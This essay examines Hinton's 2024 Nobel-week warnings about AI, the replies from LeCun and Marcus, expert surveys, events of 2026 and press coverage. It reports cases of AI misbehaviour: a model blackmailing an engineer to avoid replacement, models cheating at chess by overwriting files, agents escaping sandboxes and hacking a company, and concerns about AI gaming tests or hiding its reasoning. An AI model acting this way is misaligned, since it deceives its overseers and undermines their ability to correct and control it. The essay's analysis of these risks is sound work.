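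Hopfield's *Physics is a point of view* (2025), the published version of his lecture, has eleven slides, none of which mentions AI risk. Neither do the reports of the talk by the Canadian Press and in the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* (2024). Several slides show photographs of his teachers and colleagues. In one, he wrote that scientists' choice of problems largely determines what they achieve. Another is about his 1974 paper on kinetic proofreading, which explained how cells can copy and read genetic information with fewer mistakes than expected from simple chemistry. Hopfield wrote that the paper had led him to think about the structure of whole reaction networks instead of that of the molecules. In October he had used the same way of reasoning to warn about AI. In the slides, he went on to ask how mind emerges from brain,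 which he called the deepest question "posed by our humanity".

Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, promised to explain a complicated idea without any equations. With a few equations it takes less time. Because a Hopfield network can only move downhill in energy, it may get stuck in a shallow valley when there is a deeper one nearby. Hinton and Sejnowski made the nodes noisy. In their version node *i*, whose inputs add up to *h*ᵢ, switches on with probability

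*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*h*ᵢ))

A node with a strong positive input almost always switches on, and one whose inputs cancel out is equally likely to be on or off. The network now sometimes moves uphill, so it can get out of a shallow valley. After running for a long time, it reaches thermal equilibrium. Hinton asked the audience to imagine a vast number of identical networks running separately. Each one keeps changing, but the fraction of them in any particular state stays constant.

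Learning has two phases, which he called wake and sleep. In the wake phase the network sees real images, and the rule strengthens the connection between any two nodes that are on at the same time. In the sleep phase the network runs freely and produces images of its own, which Hinton compared to dreaming, and the rule weakens the connection between nodes that are on together. The overall change in a connection is

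Δ*w*ᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ⟩(wake) − ⟨*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ⟩(sleep)

where the angle brackets stand for the fraction of the time that both nodes are on. Suppose two nodes are on together 60 per cent of the time when the network sees images and 20 per cent of the time when it dreams. The connection then gets stronger, in proportion to the difference of 0.4. Learning stops when the two fractions match for every connection. In Hinton's words, the rule teaches the network to believe what it sees when awake and disbelieve what it dreams.

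Hinton and Sejnowski were sure this was how the brain works and expected a Nobel Prize in medicine for it. In practice the machine was much too slow, because large networks take so long to reach equilibrium. Faster versions helped two of Hinton's students improve speech recognition in 2009, and by 2012 Google was using such a system on Android phones. Researchers then found other ways to initialize deep networks and stopped using Boltzmann machines. Hinton called them "historical enzymes", because an enzyme helps a reaction happen but is not part of the result.

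The lecture illustrates one step in his warning, though he did not say so. The learning rule uses only how often pairs of nodes are on together. It contains nothing specific to edges, faces or words, and the hidden nodes get whatever they come to represent from the data. This is what he meant two days earlier when he said that nobody programs what a neural network ends up with. That point is far from showing that a machine could take control, and someone who heard only the lecture would have had no reason to think of that possibility.

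### The round table of 9 December

The 2024 edition of *Nobel Minds*, a yearly television discussion among laureates, took place in a library at the Royal Palace, with students and relatives in the audience. The University of Toronto's *In photos* (2024) lists the participants as Hinton, Hassabis, the biochemist David Baker, the geneticist Gary Ruvkun and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Hopfield was not among them. An automatic transcript on the note-taking service Coconote does not label the speakers, but the moderator often addressed them by name.

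The moderator first asked how the prize had changed their lives. Robinson had noticed that people now took what he said "much more seriously", and Hassabis called the prize an amazing platform for talking about one's subject. Hinton mentioned e-mail and requests for selfies. Robinson's answer is only slight evidence that a Nobel Prize makes people listen, because it is one economist's impression after two months and he was not talking about AI.

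When the conversation turned to whether machines would end up in charge, Hinton said people needed to do a lot of research right away on "how we remain the bosses". Several others were less worried. Hassabis thought Hinton was overrating existing systems, which were still weak at planning, reasoning and imagination, though he expected them to improve quickly. Another laureate, apparently Baker, said people have always built things that outdo them, such as cars and planes, without being troubled by it. The moderator objected that a plane still has a human pilot. One of the economists said he would worry about the people who control AI before worrying about AI itself.

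Hinton partly agreed with the economist, telling the panel that the short-term risks from "bad actors" were more urgent. They disagreed over whether loss of control is also a serious problem. Hinton said that people will give AI systems goals and let them act in the world, and that the systems may work out that they can achieve those goals better if they "just brush us aside". In this scenario, the systems would not need to hate people to do this, only to find them in the way.

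He then made an argument about international cooperation that he does not seem to have made in October. He said countries would find it very hard to work together on autonomous weapons, cybercrime or surveillance, because the big defence departments intend to go ahead, but that they would cooperate against an AI takeover because nobody wants one. The Chinese Communist Party, he said, does not want to lose control to AI either.

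Part of this argument is persuasive. Although a government may benefit when a rival has worse weapons, it gains nothing if the rival loses control of an AI that then threatens everyone, so it has a selfish reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. But that may not be enough to make governments slow down or accept limits, because each may believe that its own systems are safe and be more afraid of falling behind. Nobody wants a ruined climate either, yet Hinton had said in October that the political will to prevent it was missing. Hassabis was more guarded. When another laureate asked who had any incentive to regulate AI, Hassabis said there was going to be a coordination problem, and that leading researchers and laboratories should demand international cooperation within the next few years.

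Later the moderator asked Hinton whether the rise in productivity from automation would be good for society. He said it ought to be, because there would be more goods and services for everyone. But he expected the profits to go to big companies and the rich, and thought the wider gap between them and the people who lost their jobs would be "fertile ground for fascism".

### The award ceremony

On 10 December the King of Sweden presented the prizes at the Stockholm Concert Hall before about 1,560 guests, according to Meetings International (2024). BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"* (2024) reports that two speakers for the Nobel institutions brought up the dangers of AI.

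Astrid Söderbergh Widding, chair of the board of the Nobel Foundation, gave the opening address. After discussing the year's Peace Prize, which honoured work for nuclear disarmament, she turned to the physics prize and said the atomic bomb was a reminder that basic research "isn't only for good". She still thought science must continue to explore freely. Later she said that only "truthful, rule-based international collaboration" could manage the unimaginable consequences that genetic technologies and AI "may perhaps introduce".

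It was a striking comparison to make in front of a man about to receive a prize for AI, but she hedged it twice and did not say whether she meant misuse or loss of control. The foundation manages Nobel's money and does not choose the physics laureates, so her speech is not evidence of what the Academy thought of Hinton's warnings.

Ellen Moons, who presented the physics laureates, repeated almost exactly what she had said in October about the collective responsibility to use the technology safely and ethically.

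### The banquet speech

One laureate from each prize usually speaks at the dinner after the ceremony, mostly to give thanks. Daron Acemoglu began his speech that evening by thanking the Academy and the Nobel Foundation on behalf of himself and his two co-laureates, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Daron Acemoglu delivers remarks at 2024 Nobel Banquet* (2024). Hinton greeted the royal family and the guests and went straight to AI. He thanked no one and did not mention Hopfield or claim to speak for him, so the views in the speech are Hinton's alone. The video lasts three minutes and 22 seconds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Geoffrey Hinton Nobel Prize Acceptance Speech (2024)*. BetaKit printed the full text, which is about 250 words long, in three paragraphs of nearly equal length.

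Hinton began his banquet speech with the benefits of AI. He said that the physics and chemistry committees had recognised the dramatic progress in AI based on neural networks. This is accurate, unlike BetaKit's October paraphrase of him, which said the committee had also recognised his safety advocacy. He described the new AI as better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning. By intuition he presumably meant the way people recognise a face without working through any rules. He said the technology would provide knowledgeable assistants and raise productivity in almost every industry, which would be wonderful for all humanity "if the benefits of the increased productivity can be shared equally".

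The day before the speech, Hinton had told the round table that the benefits would not be shared equally. Job losses and inequality were the first dangers he named in the interview of 6 December, but the speech alludes to them only through that "if", and a guest at the banquet could have heard the paragraph as plain optimism.

In the second paragraph he turned to short-term risks, first those that had already arrived and then those that might come soon. AI had already created "divisive echo-chambers" by showing people content that makes them indignant. Authoritarian governments were using it for mass surveillance, and criminals were using it for phishing. In the near future, people might use it to create terrible new viruses and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. Most of this is misuse, but the echo chambers are a less obvious case because the companies that choose what people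 see online mainly want to keep their attention, and the division is a side effect.

In the speech's only request to governments, Hinton said that all of these short-term risks require "urgent and forceful attention from governments and international ...". "Forceful" suggests that he wanted more than meetings, but he did not say what action they should take. The day before, he had told the round table that countries would find it very hard to cooperate on these particular risks.

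In the third paragraph, on loss of control, Hinton said an existential threat "will arise when we create digital beings that are more intelligent than ourselves". He said "when", not "if", so he treated the arrival of both such beings and the threat as certain, but he added, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." This matches what he said on 6 December about optimists and pessimists. He did not use the word "extinction" or say that AI might kill everyone.

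He then said there was now evidence that if companies "motivated by short-term profits" create these beings, "our safety will not be the top priority". He did not describe the evidence or name a company, but he was probably thinking of OpenAI, since on the day of the announcement he had accused Sam Altman of caring more about profits than safety. His wording allows for companies with other motives, and when he resigned from Google in 2023 he had said that it acted responsibly. But his evidence can only have been about how companies treat safety now. They might take more care with a system they believed could overpower them, or less if they were racing a competitor to build it.

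Hinton then asked for research on how to prevent the new beings "from wanting to take control". This was narrower than his October call for research on how people can keep control, which would also cover a reliable off switch that worked whatever an AI wanted. Asking for AI that does not want power fits his comparison with bringing up a child. Perhaps he thought no off switch would hold for long against something more intelligent than its makers. He closed by saying that such beings "are no longer science fiction".

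Hinton did not say in his banquet speech who should pay for the research or carry it out. In October he had wanted governments to make the big companies spend more on safety, and at AI Sweden, six days before the banquet, he asked for similar pressure. In the speech he asked governments to act only on the short-term risks, not on loss of control.

An answer Hinton gave the same week may explain part of this. Asked in a question-and-answer session what responsible regulation of AI would look like, he compared the situation to the early days of climate change, the University of Toronto reported. Scientists first have to find the cause and agree on a remedy, then get politicians to act. With AI, he said, "we haven't finished the first thing yet". It makes sense to ask for research first if nobody knows which law would keep AI under control, though governments can fund research, or make companies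 fund it, before anyone knows the remedy, as he had said himself.

### What each occasion allowed

Hinton mentioned no probability, date or named law in the speech, although he had mentioned all three in the preceding days. He had given the 50 per cent probability on Friday and the range of five to 20 years on both Friday and Saturday, and on Saturday he had also cited the military exemption in the European rules. He also left out the release of model weights, which he had called crazy on Friday.

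Lack of time explains some of the omissions from Hinton's speech. His answer about risks in the filmed interview was nearly twice as long as the whole speech, so he had room for the parole example, the baby and the diaries. Time does not explain every omission, since he could have said "perhaps within 20 years" in about two seconds. Leaving out the number is consistent with his statement that nobody has any idea whether people can stay in control. Leaving out the date is harder to defend, because a government that hears of a "longer term" threat may reasonably conclude that it can wait, and Hinton thought superintelligence might be as little as four or five years away.

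The interview and the press conference had a different drawback, because Hinton depended on what people asked him. After the press conference, reporters also chose what to keep, and his regret about superintelligence was reported as regret about the arms race. At the round table other laureates could contradict him. Hassabis thought less of existing systems than he did, and one of the economists was more afraid of people. At the banquet he chose every word and nobody replied, but this also meant that nobody could ask him for his evidence about the companies.

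## Hinton's argument that people may lose control of AI, and the replies

Hinton never presented his case as a formal argument. He gave pieces of it by telephone in October 2024, in the filmed interview of 6 December and at the banquet. Together they amount to four premises:

1. AI will probably become more intelligent than people within decades.
2. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.
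3. Neural networks learn from data and nobody programs what they learn, so nobody can guarantee how they will behave.
4. Companies in pursuit of short-term profits will not put safety first.

If these claims are true, people might lose control of AI, and the companies that build it will not do enough on their own to prevent this. That is a good reason for research on control, and for governments to make the companies contribute to it, as Hinton proposed in October. It is not a reason to think a takeover is certain, or even likely, because "rarely" allows for exceptions and AI may stay under control even without a guarantee that it will.

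Hinton's estimate fits this reading. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If there is an 80 per cent chance that AI more intelligent than people arrives in that time, and only such an AI could kill everyone, then the chance of extinction given its arrival is between 12.5 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.80) and 25 per cent (0.20 ÷ 0.80), so people would probably survive. These numbers do not follow from the four premises, though. Someone could accept all four, put the risk at 1 per cent and still want the research.

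### The limits of language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is the best-known critic of his warnings. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he doubts that large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, are the way to build them. In a 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said these models lacked four abilities: understanding the physical world, remembering things persistently, reasoning and planning.

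LeCun explained some of the reasons to Manyika. A language model can give every possible next word a probability because the number of words is finite. No model can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, which contains far too much unpredictable detail. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn what to ignore, much as the gas law PV = nRT predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. He also wants them to have a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system with a good world model could plan by searching for a series of actions that leads to a chosen result. A pure language model does no such search, he said, and systems that generate many answers and pick the best do only a primitive version. He also complained that in training, experts can correct a model's answers to common questions, but uncommon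 questions are endless, and the model may answer those with nonsense.

LeCun also has a calculation, which he repeated in an interview reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, at about three bytes each. That is nearly all the public text on the internet and comes to something like 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

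16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

So a small child has already seen about as much data as the largest models have read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But the calculation doesn't show how much of that data a child needs. Most of what we see hardly changes from one second to the next, and children born blind also learn to reason and plan.

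Hinton's premise is about AI of any kind, so LeCun's point about text would not refute it even if he is right. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun said human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably with a different design. That is within the range of four to 19 years that Hinton gave in Stockholm. They disagree much more about how to build such a machine than about when it might exist, although LeCun's estimate depends on conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict.

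Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is more sceptical about the whole approach. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, written in the week of the prize, he called language models opaque and "hobbled with hallucinations". He prefers neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit rules and logic of older programs, and complained that Hinton had ridiculed it for years. If Marcus is right, Hinton's dates may be too early. But the opacity he describes supports Hinton on another point, since it is hard to guarantee the behaviour of a system that nobody can see into.

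### Fluency and understanding

Some critics think Hinton has mistaken fluent text for thought. Paris Marx, a technology critic, made this case in a column about the prize for the *Toronto Star*, republished in Disconnect. In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. It understood nothing, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Researchers now call the habit of seeing human traits in a program the "ELIZA effect". Marx cited the linguist Emily Bender, who says people like Hinton confuse a chatbot's ability to churn out text with meaning behind it.

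People felt that ELIZA understood them when it did not, which is a good reason to distrust the same feeling about other chatbots. But ELIZA is not evidence about what a much more complicated program does.

In a 2023 *New Statesman* interview, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?*, Hinton was asked for the strongest argument against his position. He replied that it all depended on whether you think ChatGPT understands what it is saying, and that he thought it did. He said understanding consisted of updating what one knows and was not a "magic internal essence". LeCun had objected that a system must act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton said this was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who cannot act on black holes. This is a fair point, though astrophysicists have acted on other physical objects since childhood. Hinton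 partly grants the objection in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, where he says that machines could in principle think without any experience of sensing and moving, but that in practice an intelligent system is much easier to build if it has sensory input.

Hinton also answered the complaint that chatbots make things up. In a talk that Marcus partly transcribed in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, he said that people do this all the time. People do often fill gaps in their memory with plausible details. This shows that making things up is compatible with understanding, but not that chatbots do it for the same reason people do. When Hinton spoke to the Nobel Prize website on the day of the announcement, he pointed to results instead, saying that neural networks were now much better at processing language than anything Chomsky's school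 of linguistics had produced.

In 2026 the dispute moved from understanding to consciousness. Hinton told an audience in New York that AI companies were creating new "beings". Marcus replied that the systems were "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. In his view, a model's output is mimicry and proves very little about its internal states, because a program trained on the internet and a person who has lived in the world may say the same thing for different reasons.

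Lichtenberg wrote that much of the urgency would disappear if Hinton were wrong about the new beings. That does not follow, because a chess program beats grandmasters whether or not it understands chess, and an AI could take control of a power grid without feeling anything. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point on Marginal Revolution in 2023. He thought Hinton was wrong about the mind, but asked why an intrinsic difference between people and AI should make dangerous AI hard to imagine.

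Whether a chatbot understands does matter in one respect. If it only imitates text it has seen, it should fail on problems that are really new, and an AI that fails in new situations is less likely to outwit people. Researchers can test this by giving it such problems, without first agreeing on what understanding is.

Bender also objects to Hinton's priorities. She told Marx that people like Hinton would rather think about an "imaginary sci-fi villain" than about their own part in present harms. This criticism could be fair even if all four premises are true. It fits what Hinton said in May 2023, when he told CNN that concerns about present harms "weren't as existentially serious", better than what he said during Nobel Week, when he called the short-term risks more urgent.

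### Whether intelligence brings a wish for power

LeCun's main reason for not worrying is that intelligence does not require a desire for control. According to a reader's comment on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he holds that nothing shows a desire for self-preservation or dominance to be inherent in intelligence. Humans have such desires, but they evolved from apes that competed for food and rank, and a machine need not inherit them.

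LeCun and Manyika discuss a counterexample to Hinton's claim that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. LeCun expects AI systems to work like a staff of research assistants. He says professors often supervise students who are smarter than they are, and people will likewise tell AI what to work on: "we will still be their boss." But a student needs the professor's signature to get a degree, both are subject to the same laws, and the gap in intelligence between them is small. Hinton's own exception, a baby controlling its mother, also involves a small gap. He admitted in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that there is "not much difference in intelligence" between the two. Neither example is much evidence about whether people could control a machine that is as far ahead of them as they are ahead of dogs.

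Hinton replies to LeCun that an AI could seek power without any inborn desire for it. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, in August 2025 that intelligent AI systems will quickly develop two sub-goals, to stay alive and "to get more control". Researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence. For example, an AI told to keep a factory's costs as low as possible for ten years cannot do so if someone switches it off in the second year, and it could do the task better with more money and computing power. Staying on and gaining resources would therefore help it with this task, and with almost any other long task, even if it felt neither fear nor ambition.

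Instrumental convergence shows that a capable agent would often have a reason to seek power, but not that it "will" do so, because that also depends on its other goals. The reasoning applies to systems that pursue goals over long periods with some freedom in how they do it. Buying computers would not help a program that translates a page. Designers can also make obedience part of the goal, so that resisting a shutdown would count as a failure for the factory AI.

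By 2025 there were some examples. Egan noted that in one test a model tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that researchers found AI systems cheating at chess by overwriting the game's files. Such tests show that models can do these things without anyone telling them to, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

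### The baby and its mother

Hinton's only good example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. When the baby cries, she feeds it or picks it up, often against her own wishes. Zhao (2025) reports Hinton's explanation that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for looking after it and that she really cares. The baby can make her serve a few of its needs, but it cannot tell her where to live, correct her mistakes or replace her with someone better, and most of the time it has no idea what she is doing.

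In Hinton's example, a baby has much less control over its mother than people usually mean by controlling AI, which includes being able to correct it and switch it off. The baby survives because its mother wants it to, so the example is one of being cared for.

The comparison with mothers and babies may not carry over to machines. Over millions of years, mothers who ignored their babies left fewer descendants. Nothing comparable has happened to AI, whose training rewards whatever scores well by the company's measures. Babies also grow up, so a mother's power over her child lasts only a few years, whereas people would always be less capable than a superintelligent AI. And maternal care sometimes fails. Other adults can then step in, but nobody could if the world's most capable AI stopped caring about people.

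Hinton nevertheless turned the example into a proposal. At the December 2024 round table, he had wanted research on how "we remain the bosses". Eight months later, at Ai4, he said that people should stop acting as the boss and relate to superintelligent AI as a child does to its mother, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He said that keeping AI submissive was "not going to work", because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restriction, and that developers should instead give AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares about people. He later said that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother", according to TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site.

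In December 2025 Hinton said he had held this view for only a few months. He had come close to it in his banquet speech, when he called for research on how to keep the new beings from wanting to take control. But an AI that does not want control might still take orders, while an AI mother would decide for itself what is good for people. With this proposal, Hinton gives up much of what he had been trying to preserve in October 2024.

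He argued that the instinct would last, since most AI mothers would not want to get rid of it "because they don't want us to die". This is the same kind of reasoning as the argument about staying switched on. An agent that cares about people can foresee that it would harm them if it stopped caring, so it has a reason to keep caring. But the reasoning works equally well for an instinct that is slightly wrong. An AI that cared about people's safety but not their freedom would have just as much reason to resist correction. Hinton also limited his claim to most AI mothers, and he admitted that it was not clear to him how to build the instinct.

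Others at the conference disliked the idea. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of image recognition and a longtime friend of Hinton's, called it "the wrong way to frame it" and said that nobody should have to give up human dignity. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, preferred a collaborative relationship between people and AI. TechCentral.ie's columnist found the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine, though changing the metaphor to fix this would leave the technical problem unsolved.

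According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*, LeCun wrote that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version" of something LeCun had been saying for years. LeCun wants to hardwire AI so that it can only pursue objectives that people give it, within guardrails. Both men want to build good behaviour in from the start, and TechSpot presented them as agreeing. But in LeCun's version people still set the objectives, an arrangement Hinton had just said would fail.

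### Training and guarantees

LeCun's design is also the best reply to Hinton's claim that nobody can guarantee how AI will behave because nobody programs it. An AI with a world model would predict the result of each plan it considered. Engineers could write a rule that rejects any plan whose predicted result breaks a guardrail, and the rule would apply to every action, whatever the system had learned in training. LeCun thinks this would make AI safe by construction, and he compares it to the careful engineering and regulation of aircraft.

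The world model in this design would itself be a trained network, so a rule against hurting people would protect them only as well as the system could predict who will get hurt and judge what counts as hurt. If those predictions were reliable, the design would make behaviour easier to control, but some uncertainty would remain. LeCun says that AI of this kind still needs conceptual breakthroughs, so nobody has yet shown that the guardrails hold in a system as capable as a person.

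A simpler objection is that people already rely on many things they cannot guarantee. Nobody programs pilots, for example, but airlines test them. Companies can test networks too, often more thoroughly, because they can run the same frozen model thousands of times. Hinton had made this point himself when he discussed racial bias in parole decisions. But a test is only informative if the system behaves the same way afterwards. An AI that can tell when it is being tested can behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

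Some AI systems reason in words that people can read, which gives their makers a chance to notice a bad plan. Hinton later worried that they could lose this chance. In eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*, he says he would not be surprised if these systems developed their own language for thinking. Hopfield, who started from the physics of collective behaviour, had also worried that builders cannot foresee everything their systems will do.

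### Profit and safety

In 2024 Hinton offered little evidence against the companies beyond his criticism of Sam Altman. He was more specific in April 2025. Rogelberg reported him saying that large companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was "hardly any regulation as it is". He told Fortune that "short-term profits" were driving the owners' research.

By June 2026 Hinton had an explanation based on competition rather than anyone's character. Lichtenberg reports that he compared AI companies to warring bands of chimpanzees. Competition between bands had favoured loyalty to one's own group and nastiness to others, without anyone designing it that way. Hinton argued that competition between companies favours the AI that can do the most things, so he did not expect the result to be nice to people. He said that someone with stock options would build a huge computer and get on with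 it, whereas someone who cared about humanity's future might try many different approaches in the hope of producing better beings.

An economist could object that unsafe products are bad for business, since aircraft makers also want profits and flying is very safe. However, aircraft makers answer to regulators, which is roughly what Hinton wants for AI. They have also learned from past crashes, which wouldn't be possible after an accident that nobody survives. A company can lose no more than it is worth, while the harm from losing control would fall on everyone, so even a company that calculates carefully will spend too little on preventing it. This doesn't mean that companies spend nothing on safety or that all of them are equally careless; Hinton praised Google in 2023, for example.

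### What divides the experts

LeCun and Hinton have both been arguing in public for years. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a larger group which parts of the argument they accepted. Field e-mailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. The respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

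| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI will be a tool without goals or drives of its own | 37% |
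| We can always just turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI | 27% |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Respondents who regarded AI as a tool tended to think that they could switch it off and that others exaggerated the danger. Those who expected AI to act more like an agent tended to take catastrophic risks seriously and to expect AI to protect itself. Field calls these views "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". They closely match LeCun's and Hinton's respective positions on whether clever machines will seek power.

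Hinton's conclusion had far more support than his premises. Since 77 per cent wanted researchers to be concerned and 43 per cent thought the risks overstated, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone who thinks Hinton exaggerates may still want researchers to look into the problem.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the research. About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and people who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field gave respondents a short text to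 read, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. Ignorance of the research does not explain LeCun's view, because he has been publishing his own safety proposals for years.

The sample was small, and most of its safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship that Field also attended. The percentages are a rough guide to what respondents thought, and respondents answered the questions about how far away AGI is before the events of 2026.

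### The evidence of 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that volunteers who maintain Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verified that the proof is correct. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on AI risk, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

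In late May Hinton predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. He said mathematics is a closed system in which AI can invent conjectures, test them and learn from its failures. He thought language models could do something similar, without much new data, by looking for contradictions among their own beliefs.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude had also relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of human-written mathematics. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. In medicine or business, no program can check an answer the way Lean checks a proof.

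Yudkowsky and Marcus agree more than their tone suggests. Both think the methods work best where a computer can test the answer. Yudkowsky argues that this includes much of AI research, since a company can test whether a new program runs or a new model scores higher. If AI can speed up the work of improving AI, which Deep Blue could not do, progress in testable fields could soon bring progress elsewhere.

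Hinton's premise that AI will surpass people within decades therefore looks much stronger than it did in Stockholm. In an older survey of AI researchers that Field cites, the median estimate for when AI would exceed human performance was 2061, which now looks late. At the end of November, LeCun still said that text alone can never lead to human-level AI. The proof does not refute him, because checking proofs with Lean adds something that text does not provide. But he had also said that language models lacked four abilities, including reasoning, and the claim about reasoning no longer holds, at least in mathematics.

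Several incidents the same year provided evidence about whether people can control AI. Agents got out of sandboxes, the closed test environments meant to keep them away from other systems, and in July some of OpenAI's agents hacked another company. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun blamed people for the incidents and considered them totally preventable. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

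LeCun may well be right that the agents had no wish for power, but Hinton's argument does not depend on such a wish. At the 2024 round table, Hinton described systems that push people aside because doing so helps them reach a goal that people gave them. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to complete its task is a small example of this. If many AI laboratories do not understand basic cybersecurity, as LeCun says, that also supports Hinton's view that the companies are not putting safety first. The incidents are weaker evidence that people cannot control something more intelligent than themselves, since better sandboxes might have stopped these agents, though they might not stop a much more capable one.

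Company conduct was otherwise mixed. In the spring OpenAI published a 13-page paper that called for something like a New Deal to prepare for superintelligence. Hinton replied that everybody was going for more intelligence and nobody was putting much effort into making AI care about people. That is an overstatement, because the large laboratories employ safety researchers. Forlini mentions that some staff had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. People inside the companies therefore take the danger seriously, but they may not be able to slow the work down.

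LeCun has changed his mind least. In October 2026 he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he thought it "incredibly destructive" for heads of AI companies, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to say that it could. Marcus has changed his view a little on what AI can do, but not on whether the models understand anything. In October 2024 he wrote that language models had brought no robust solution to any particular problem. Two years later, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he allowed that OpenAI's unreleased mathematical system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or a clever use of Lean with no wider application. Since Lean is a symbolic program, he can also count the recent proofs as a success for the combination he had recommended.

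Hinton has changed his remedy more than his forecast. In August 2025 he still expected superintelligence in five to 20 years, although in Stockholm he had subtracted a year from his estimate because a year had passed. He dismissed a pause as unrealistic in 2023 but has since called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. In the talk BetaKit reported, he also said more powerful AI was inevitable because it is so useful. He may support a ban without expecting one, which could be why he now spends so much of his time on what goals AI should have.

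## How news organisations reported the warnings

Most people who heard the laureates' warnings heard them through news stories that were mainly about the prize. Nobody seems to have systematically collected these stories and published a count of what they contained. The twelve English-language articles in the table below are only examples, and are too few to show how common anything was in the press as a whole.

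### Where the warning appeared

News agencies had the widest reach because many other outlets reprint their stories. The Associated Press mentioned the danger in its first sentence. *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics*, the version that ran on ABC News, said that machine learning is changing how people work and live but "also creates new threats for humanity". An earlier version, the Associated Press' *Nobel Prize in physics awarded to 2 scientists for discoveries that enabled artificial intelligence* (2024), had ended the sentence with "one of the winners said". Without those words, the agency stated Hinton's opinion as fact.

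Reuters' *Nobel prize in physics goes to machine learning pioneers* (2024) had a neutral headline but mentioned the dangers in its second paragraph and quoted Hinton on AI "getting out of control" in its fourth. BBC News' *'Godfather of AI' shares Nobel Physics Prize* (2024) first mentioned his warnings in its third sentence. Other articles put the warnings in the headline, including the *Independent*'s *Nobel Prize in Physics awarded to ‘godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Griffin, 2024) and Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) covered the warnings in two sentences near the end.

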